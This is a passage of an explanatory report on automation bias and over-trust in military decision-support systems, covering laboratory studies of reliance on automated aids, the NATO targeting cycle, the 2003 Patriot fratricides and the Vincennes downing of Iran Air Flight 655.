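# Automation Bias and Over-Trust in Military Decision-Support Systems

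## What automation bias is and how recommendations enter military decisions

A military decision-support system is software that gives information, rankings or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Much of the older software follows fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems find statistical patterns in drone video, satellite images or intercepted communications, and a user often cannot trace how the system reached its output. Commanders use these systems for supply and maintenance as well as for fighting. Targeting, which means choosing whom or what to attack and how, is among the riskiest uses.

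These systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack a target without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, an attack can follow at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The same air-defence battery can have a manual mode and an automatic one, so the hardware alone does not determine which category a system belongs to. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that autonomous weapons have received most of the attention so far. This may be because people are reassured that decision support keeps a human in the loop, meaning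 that a person must approve an action before anyone carries it out. How effective that safeguard is depends on what the person does before approving.

### Relying too much, checking too little, refusing good advice

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of error that result. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong automated recommendation. For example, an officer might approve a strike because the software labels a water tanker as a rocket launcher, even though the drone picture shows a water tanker. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a radar operator might notice a fast, low-flying contact on the raw display but not report it because the software has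 not marked it.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. On most days it has no visible consequence. For example, an analyst might be required to recheck one in ten of the software's vehicle labels by hand. If she finds no mistakes for a month, she might stop checking, even though the system still gets one label in twenty wrong. Complacency seems especially likely with systems that are nearly always right.

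Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing: rejecting or discounting an algorithm's advice although it is at least as good as the alternative. A patrol leader shows algorithm aversion if he ignores a route-planning program's warning of a roadside bomb because its last warning was false, even though the program's record over the year is better than his own guesses. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a person cannot over-trust a system and be averse to it at the same time, but can avoid both. Someone who avoids both may have calibrated trust, meaning that her trust in the system matches how often it is right in the conditions at hand.

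### When following the machine is reasonable

Whether reliance on a system counts as bias depends on how accurate the system and its user are. Suppose a system sorts vehicles into military and civilian and is right 95% of the time, while an unaided analyst is right 85% of the time. Over 1,000 vehicles, the system makes 50 mistakes and the analyst makes 150. An officer who knows nothing else about a vehicle should go with the system, and doing so is not over-trust. The system is also more likely to be right when the two disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 185 of the 1,000 vehicles, and the system will be right about roughly 142 of those, or 77%.

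The officer may also have evidence about the specific case. For example, the system has labelled a truck as military, but live video shows people unloading stretchers from it. If 95% of the system's "military" labels are correct, 950 of every 1,000 trucks with that label are military and 50 are civilian. If stretchers are seen at 1% of the military trucks and 40% of the civilian ones, they will appear at about 10 military trucks and 20 civilian ones. The label is therefore probably wrong in this case, by about two to one, even though 95% of such labels are correct overall. Following it here is automation bias, and the officer cannot justify doing so by citing the 95% figure.

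The starting odds are 19 to 1 that the system's label is right, so the label becomes more likely wrong than right only if the officer sees something more than 19 times as common with wrong labels as with right ones. That threshold treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept for an air strike. If hitting a civilian truck is nine times worse than letting a military one go, the officer should be at least 90% sure before attacking. Evidence only a little more than twice as common with wrong labels as with right ones is then enough reason to hold fire.

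An overall accuracy figure can mislead in two ways. First, it can hide differences between settings. A system that is right 99% of the time in open desert and 75% of the time in towns will average 95% if five in six cases come from the desert. In the towns, the analyst is more accurate than the system if she is still right 85% of the time. Second, accuracy over everything a system examines differs from accuracy over what it flags. Suppose software screens 1,000 men, of whom 20 are fighters, and correctly classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. It will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so fewer than three in ten of its flags are correct even though it is 95% accurate overall.

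These calculations all require ground truth, meaning knowledge of what was actually true, established independently of the system's output. This can be hard to get in war because an attack may destroy the evidence of who was in a building. Approvals can't replace it, because counting approved recommendations as correct only measures how often people agreed with the system.

### From detection to strike

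Armed forces do not normally attack based on a single label. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment after the attack. The path of one imaginary target, a warehouse at the edge of a town, shows how many people are involved in a decision.

A drone films trucks arriving at a warehouse at night, and an analyst notices them. Intelligence staff then try to identify the site. In NATO's usage, positive identification provides "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective. It covers function as well as location, so exact coordinates for the warehouse are not enough. If the case looks good, a command nominates the warehouse, which joins a list of candidates awaiting validation.

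Operations staff then lead the validation, checking that an attack would fit the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources behind the target are accurate and credible. A validation board, chaired by the joint force commander or a delegate and supported by legal and intelligence staff, decides whether the warehouse goes on a target list. Specialists match a weapon to the building and estimate collateral damage, the unintended casualties and destruction that an attack might cause. In American doctrine, as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the estimate describes the risk, and the commander makes the decision. The doctrine also includes an extra check, vetting, in which intelligence agencies review targets at high risk of being mischaracterised. It is optional, on the ground that vetting every target would overstretch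 the agencies.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* identifies Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as the most prominent source of the duty to verify a target before attacking it. The rule for handling any remaining doubt is less settled, even among allies. Under NATO's text, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt, but the United States entered a reservation against that presumption.

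Once the commander approves the prioritised target list, it amounts to a formal order to subordinate commands to engage those targets. Each strike still falls under target engagement authority, NATO's term for a commander's authority to approve an engagement. The commander may delegate this authority where the rules permit. For targets that arise during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, staff have to settle the same questions much faster.

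Software can now contribute at every step. Kahn and colleagues (2026) write that US Central Command has reportedly used one such system, the Maven Smart System, extensively in the war against Iran. The table lists the kinds of contribution described by Blanchard and Bruun and by Nadibaidze and colleagues, alongside the people who formally decide. Much of what the public knows about the use of these systems comes from press and company accounts, which Nadibaidze and colleagues could not verify independently.

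| Step | What software can contribute | Who formally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flags objects and people in drone video and other sensor data | Intelligence staff, who choose what to pursue |
| Identification | Links a person or place to known suspects through contacts and patterns of movement | Intelligence staff |
| Nomination | Generates and ranks lists of possible targets | The command that submits the target |
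| Legal and collateral-damage review | Maps nearby infrastructure to improve damage estimates, a use that some commentators propose | The validation board, with legal advice |
| Approval | Compares courses of action and suggests weapons | The joint force commander |
| Strike | Tracks the target and alerts operators when it reaches a given place | The commander who holds target engagement authority |

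A person or a board makes every decision in the right-hand column, but most of the work comes before the commander sees anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90% of targeting. If software picked the warehouse out of several thousand buildings, nobody later in the process will consider the buildings it passed over. And if the board's folder rests on the same data that produced the identification, the board's agreement adds little, because five reviews of the same evidence are worth much less than five reviews that each draw on a separate source.

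### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Formal delegation is an explicit order, rule or doctrine that gives a system or person the power to decide. A commander delegates formally by passing engagement authority to a subordinate or by ordering an air-defence battery into automatic mode. A system's output has de facto authority when people routinely act on it, whether or not any rule gives it that authority. American policy, for example, provides for human oversight of the use of force, so if personnel followed a system's recommendation on using force without real scrutiny, that recommendation would have de facto authority.

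The worry that humans will merely approve a system's recommendations is common. Blanchard and Bruun describe the human becoming a "passive approver", and Nadibaidze and colleagues write of "rubber stamps". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium until, among other conditions, states ensure that life-and-death decisions "are not de facto automated". The first two describe a risk and the third is an advocate's demand, so none of them is evidence of how often this happens.

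To detect automation bias, one should check whether reviewers reject the recommendations that are wrong. A high approval rate proves little, because a reviewer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may be using a system that is right 95 times in 100. The number of rejections doesn't prove much either. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and a reviewer rejected 50 at random, the reviewer would catch about two or three of the errors. If it isn't known which recommendations were wrong, one can change the system's output, keep the other evidence the same, and see whether the decision changes.

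A system's accuracy can justify the de facto authority of its output. Gun crews act on a fire-control computer's elevation without redoing the arithmetic, and they would shoot worse if they redid it. Finding that an output determines what people do in practice therefore does not show that they trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

An individual's automation bias concerns how that person weighs a system's output. Over-trust is institutional when an organisation's procedures, staffing, tempo and training build in more reliance on a system than the evidence supports, whatever any one operator believes. For example, an officer who distrusts the software may want half an hour to check each target, but if her headquarters expects 80 decisions in an eight-hour shift, she has six minutes for each. Most of the recommendations will go through unchecked, and a course on automation bias would not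 help because she does not have that bias. Kahn and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that organisations can embed the bias through their choices about doctrine, training and procedure. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* notes that legal discussion of target verification has tended to focus instead on operators' knowledge, their biases and the time they have to decide. Operators usually do not control how much time they have.

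A system's recommendations might come to determine decisions in practice, even if nobody chose to give them that role. The change would be hard to find in the paperwork, which would still show a named person's approval at each step. An investigator would have to find out how long each approval took, what other evidence the approver had, and what happened to the recommendations that were wrong.

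## Laboratory studies of reliance on systems that are usually right

Experiments can supply ground truth that is hard to get in war. A researcher can plant known errors in an automated aid and compare how people perform the same task with and without it. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits ran the founding experiments on automation bias in the 1990s, well before machine learning was used in targeting.

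### Pilots and students with a faulty aid

In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. The automated checklist therefore seems to account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

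Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates spent a little over an hour on a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

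Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpit design.

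However, the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down the average scores. Its middle rows are calculated from the error counts and totals Skitka gives.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
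| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the others. The results support this for the events on which the aid failed, but not for the total scores. Even on those events, the comparison somewhat favors the unaided students. Any response to the six silent events counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. The total scores also imply that the unaided students got full marks on the six wrong instructions, which they never received.

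Students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on the other twelve. The aid therefore did more harm than good if a mistake on one of those twelve is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event. In a cockpit or a targeting cell, the ratio could easily be higher, but it could also be lower, because the events an aid routinely gets right may include a real missile.

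The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. On average they believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. Those who believed that it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of the wrong ones. Their scepticism may have protected them, or they may have become sceptical because they looked at the gauges, which was the only way to discover that an instruction was wrong.

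### Constant accuracy and varying accuracy

The experiments on complacency varied how predictable an aid's accuracy was. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. They always did two of them, tracking and fuel management, by hand. In the third, a computer monitored four meters for malfunctions and corrected those it detected, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block.

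For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them, and nine of the 16 for others. For the other half, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both the constant and varying conditions.

The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block, but the group with varying reliability did better in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, that group caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. More surprisingly, whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. Participants became complacent even when the computer consistently missed seven out of 16 malfunctions.

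Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. The difference in failure detection between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the meters, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Poor eyesight or an unclear display therefore can't explain the misses in the three-task version, which happened because participants were looking elsewhere.

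Participants in the 1992 experiment also had some reason to pay less attention to the meters. The researchers told them to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks because the computer was monitoring the meters, though they also told them to supervise it. Automation is intended largely to free attention for other work, and in a companion experiment in the same report, participants tracked more accurately when the computer handled one of the other tasks. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence that someone allocated attention badly. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because one group caught far more failures than the other under the same instructions and workload.

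Jovchevski and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017) for evidence that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace. The difficulty of checking may explain the difference from the 1993 result. Anyone can see at a glance that a pointer has left its normal range, but a radiologist checking a computer's reading of a scan has to read the scan again. Checking whether a man in drone video is a fighter seems much more like reading a scan than watching a pointer.

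These findings suggest that a system's steady performance over a long deployment is a poor guide to how well its users are supervising it. In the high-reliability condition, the computer left the operator only two of the 16 malfunctions to catch. If she caught one of them, the combined score would be 15 out of 16, which looks respectable. If the computer then stopped working and she went on catching half, she would find eight. None of this means that armed forces should make their software erratic.

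### Recommending an action in a targeting task

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a task closer to targeting than the gauge and fuel-tank tasks. Eighteen participants did a "sensor-to-shooter" exercise, deciding which enemy target to engage and which friendly unit should engage it. In one condition the software only showed relevant information, such as the distances between units. In three others it recommended engagements, giving a full ranking, a shortlist or a single best choice. The researchers also set the software to be right either 80% or 60% of the time.

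Participants decided faster with the software than without it when it was right. At the higher of the two reliability levels, wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of decisions more than wrong information did, but at the lower level both reduced accuracy.

A plausible explanation is that people who receive only information still have to work out the decision themselves. Someone reading a table of distances has to compare the units and may notice that one figure is absurd. Someone given the best pairing can skip the comparison, and so loses that chance to notice the error. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, also found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action. A ranked list of nominated targets is a recommendation, even if the screen labels it "information". Still, a simulation with eighteen people is weak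 evidence of the size of the effect in a headquarters.

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) defines automation bias to include both disregarding information that contradicts a computer's solution and never searching for such information once the computer has produced one. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first strong automation bias and the second weak. In the case of the truck with stretchers, an officer shows the weak form if she approves the strike without opening the live video, and the strong form if she sees the stretchers but approves anyway because the software labels the truck "military".

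A shortage of time makes the weak form more likely, because opening the video takes longer than agreeing with the system. But Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. Errors made at a pace set by headquarters are better described as institutional over-trust.

Even a record that she opened the video would not show that she had checked it, because people can look directly at contradictory evidence without taking it in. A log of which windows an operator opened may therefore overstate how much the operator checked.

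### How success leads to less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's review also offers one explanation for both complacency and automation bias. It begins with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to leave a system unwatched. A reliable and consistent system increases this readiness, and the person's general attitude to technology can too. Circumstances then determine whether the person acts on it. If several tasks compete for attention, the person checks the raw data behind the automated output less often or less carefully.

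This lapse has no visible effect while the system is right, but when the system is wrong, the person may make an omission or commission error. In this account, complacency and both types of error result from how the person divides attention between the automation and everything else.

Most lapses in checking do no harm because the system was right anyway, so the person learns that she can check less. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness". Noticing a system failure lowers her trust and draws her attention back to the raw data.

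An analyst who checks a system's output less often finds fewer of its errors, so the system can seem more reliable to her even though it has not improved. Suppose a system labels one vehicle in 20 wrongly, and she discovers an error only by rechecking the label. If she rechecks every label, she will find an error about once in 20 vehicles. If she rechecks one in ten, she will find one about once in 200, and if she rechecks one in fifty, about once in 1,000. Even after 20 rechecks, there is a 36% chance that she will have found no errors.

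In the 1992 study of varying reliability, an undetected malfunction disappeared after ten seconds, and participants received feedback only when they responded correctly. A person who missed a malfunction could therefore go on believing that none had occurred.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to trust. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both phenomena to over-trust, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite several later works that do the same, including one by Romeo and Conti from 2025. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that people use automation mainly to save mental effort, and that belief in the superiority of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. The students who underestimated their aid and obeyed it anyway fit this second view better. Showing people a system's true error rate may help if they are mistaken about its accuracy, but if they are saving effort,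 they might already know the error rate and still not check.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why people err when they use computer support, and so lead to ineffective remedies. They are mainly concerned with omission errors with alerting systems, which they examine partly through a case study in health care. If the software misses a faint tumour, for example, someone reading the scan might miss it too simply because it is hard to see, and might have missed it without the software. This objection weighs against any study that counts only the misses people share with the software, but less against the student experiment, where people without the aid noticed nearly all the events that people with it overlooked.

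### Experience, expertise and a second person

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers, and missing a gauge put no lives at risk. The evidence suggests that professional training helps less than one would hope, and that more experienced professionals sometimes do worse. Three-quarters of Mosier's pilots shut down the wrong engine on the automated checklist's advice, and in a later study she and her colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

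Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms with the help of a system that sometimes gave wrong recommendations. The wrong recommendations reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them.

The two results may be compatible if knowledge of the work and experience with the machine affect reliance differently. A senior radiologist has a well-formed opinion to weigh against a bad recommendation. A senior pilot does too, but may also have spent thousands of hours with automation that raised an alert whenever something was wrong, and so has had more time to learn to assume that all is well when there is no alert. This explanation is speculative, and the tasks differed in other ways. If it is correct, an intelligence officer's long service would protect her most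 when the software is new to her and she still makes her own assessment first.

Using professional participants only partly answers the objection about students, because errors in a simulator or on a test set of mammograms harm no one. Higher stakes might make people check more, but they might also make people more reluctant to overrule a machine and take the blame. The founding experiments cannot show which effect would be larger in a targeting cell.

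Skitka tested whether adding a second person works as a safeguard, using another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Again the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Working in pairs made no significant difference to omission or commission errors, which averaged 1.85 and 3.25, each out of six, across the whole experiment. If two people each miss 31% of unannounced events and their misses are independent, both will miss about 10%, but the pairs showed nothing like that improvement. Both people were watching the same screen and receiving the same prompts, so their errors were probably far from independent, and each may have left some of the watching to the other. Skitka reports that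 a related simulation with pilots working in pairs also found automation bias, although that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

These pairs were not much like a military staff. A targeting board has several specialists, and a lawyer and an intelligence officer ought to look for different things. The result is most relevant when a second reviewer sees the same software output as the first and has other work to do.

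### What happens after a failure

If noticing a failure restores attention, complacency might end after the first bad mistake. The 1992 experiment partly tested this. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved, but still did worse than those who had worked with varying reliability. Both groups had performed well, and about equally, when they monitored by hand in training.

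Recovery was incomplete even though this breakdown was total and lasted two full blocks. A single wrong label in a working system is much easier to miss and to forget. The experiment ended with the breakdown, so it did not measure how long the extra vigilance would have lasted once the computer was working again. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, vigilance would decline gradually, because each later success would again make checking seem unnecessary.

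Repeated false alarms tend to make people less willing to act on an alert, while missed events tend to make them less willing to assume all is well when the system gives no alert. An air-defence operator who has just seen the software raise a false alarm may therefore doubt its next warning but still not look for aircraft it has failed to flag.

Seeing a system make a mistake does not necessarily give people the right amount of caution. Jovchevski and colleagues regard automation bias as a robust risk across many fields, but they also cite research on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). In that research, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its advice even though the algorithm outperformed human judgment.

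## Patriot and Aegis, two air-defence systems used in different ways

Air defence offers some evidence of how people treat a machine's output when a mistake can kill someone, which the laboratory experiments could not show. Crews have worked for decades with software that classifies aircraft and missiles, and official inquiries have examined several of their mistakes closely. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air- and missile-defence system, and Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard equivalent. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf.

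### From radar track to missile launch

Each system keeps a running record, called a track, of each object its radar detects. To identify the object, the crew or the computer uses its position, its movement, the signals it gives off and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A ground station or ship transmits the IFF signal, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken.

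Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems function by function in their 2024 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The table summarizes their comparison.

| What the computer does | Patriot's name for it | Aegis's name for it | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the track | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels the track as friend, unknown or hostile |
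| Labels the track | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine | Can review the label |
| Picks out threatening tracks | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Decides whether to fire |
| Fires at tracks that meet set criteria | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt the engagement |

The last two rows differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire if the crew is distracted or undecided, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless someone intervenes. An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, but only if he realises within seconds that the target is wrong.

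In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts more than 35 years of work on Patriot, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the Army. A contractor's engineer told him that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and ambiguous. Its automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement once it had begun.

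### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

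The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar display indicating an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading directly at them. An IFF interrogation got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The classification was wrong mainly because the programmed criteria were too broad. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent happened to meet them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

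The aircraft's IFF had also failed without the crew knowing, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit warnings did not cover. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but those codes might not have helped if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF unit.

The battery also lacked outside information because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry describes nothing on the crew's own displays that contradicted the symbol. Their best remaining check was to wait, although this might have killed them if the missile had been real. The board judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

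### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April a Patriot unit detected a track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. There was no missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. That type of interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. According to Hawley, this one found an F/A-18 where the missile should have been. The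 Register (2004) identified the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the reprimand was unwarranted.

On his account, the director had not yet decided to act on the false classification, so this was hardly a case of a person believing it too readily. The new precaution had made "ready" equivalent to "fire" for any battery in automatic mode, but when the director gave the order, he either did not know that the batteries were in that mode or forgot it under pressure. The system produced the false track, but the over-reliance lay in leaving the batteries in automatic mode, with so little to prevent a false track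 from leading to a launch.

### How trusting Patriot became normal

The Army trusted Patriot less at first. When it first fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on had found the engagement logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Patriot had gained a limited ability to intercept ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one. He described the Army as "very full of itself" after the war. It then cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues note, the Army's Patriot manual made automatic engagement the default.

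UK Ministry of Defence investigators found that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that crews practised recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley adds that units judged a crew ready for duty by whether it completed set procedures. This gave operators little reason to practise doubting the system's classifications, since a crew could have passed every test without ever rejecting a false target.

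Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished 1992 paper, but system and training developers had not acted on it. He returned to the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), which the Army's own behavioural research institute published. After the war, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) published a version of the 1992 paper in *The Human Side of Automation*. Hawley is describing the vindication of his own warning, so his account calls for some caution, but other inquiries support much of it.

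The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one.

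With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate per sortie produced a poor record. Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or once in every 20,500, but Hawley counts only eleven engagements in total, so 18% were against friendly aircraft. The record was worse for targets classified as anti-radiation missiles. If these counts are complete, the only one Patriot engaged in the war was the Tornado. Patriot did much better against real ballistic missiles, where eight of the nine engagements were judged successes and the ninth a probable success. A crew therefore could not judge from Patriot's overall success how far to trust the anti-radiation missile symbol.

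It is less clear that the individual operators showed automation bias. Cummings concluded that they did, and Hawley lists crews' unwarranted reliance on automation as a major contributor to both losses. But institutional over-trust describes the Tornado case better. The Patriot crew saw a threat symbol, received no IFF reply, had a minute to decide and had instructions to trust the system. They did not know how rarely the symbol would be right in Iraq, and nobody had trained them to find out.

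The two losses also differ in how much authority the Army had formally delegated. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system had been formally delegated the decision to fire. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British summary does not name the mode in the Tornado case, but it describes a crew deciding to launch, which fits semi-automatic mode. If so, the decision was formally the crew's, but the system's classification determined it in practice. Hawley concludes more generally that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

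### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare what the crew remembered with what the sensors recorded. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) combines his report with reviews by General George Crist, who headed Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

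On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield Iran used for both civilian and military flights. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the American holiday weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure and three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor. Its crew did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

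An operator checked the contact with an IFF console and got a Mode II reply with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was transmitting only Mode III. The console picked up replies from within a set range, which the operator had to move by hand to follow a target. He had first set it over Bandar Abbas, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The crew received the Mode II signal once, or possibly twice, in the first minutes and never again. By then someone had entered the aircraft into the ship's system as an F-14.

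As the airliner came closer, a petty officer reported over an internal voice circuit that it was descending and gaining speed. The tapes and the petty officer's own console showed it climbing. The officer coordinating air defence passed the report to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own display. He later explained that he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who had reported it.

Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited until it was about nine miles away to give the order. The ship had first detected the aircraft only seven minutes and five seconds earlier. Rogers had known about it for roughly four minutes, and Crist estimated that he actually had less than one minute to decide. His display was set to the gunboats for much of that time. All 290 people on board the airliner died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error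 in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

### Over-trust or rejection?

People have cited this case both as an example of a crew trusting a sophisticated system too much and as an example of a crew rejecting a system that was right. Kahn and colleagues take the second view in their 2026 paper, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew substituted their own wrong judgment. They make a similar claim in their 2024 paper, relying on a 2018 article by Anthony Tingle.

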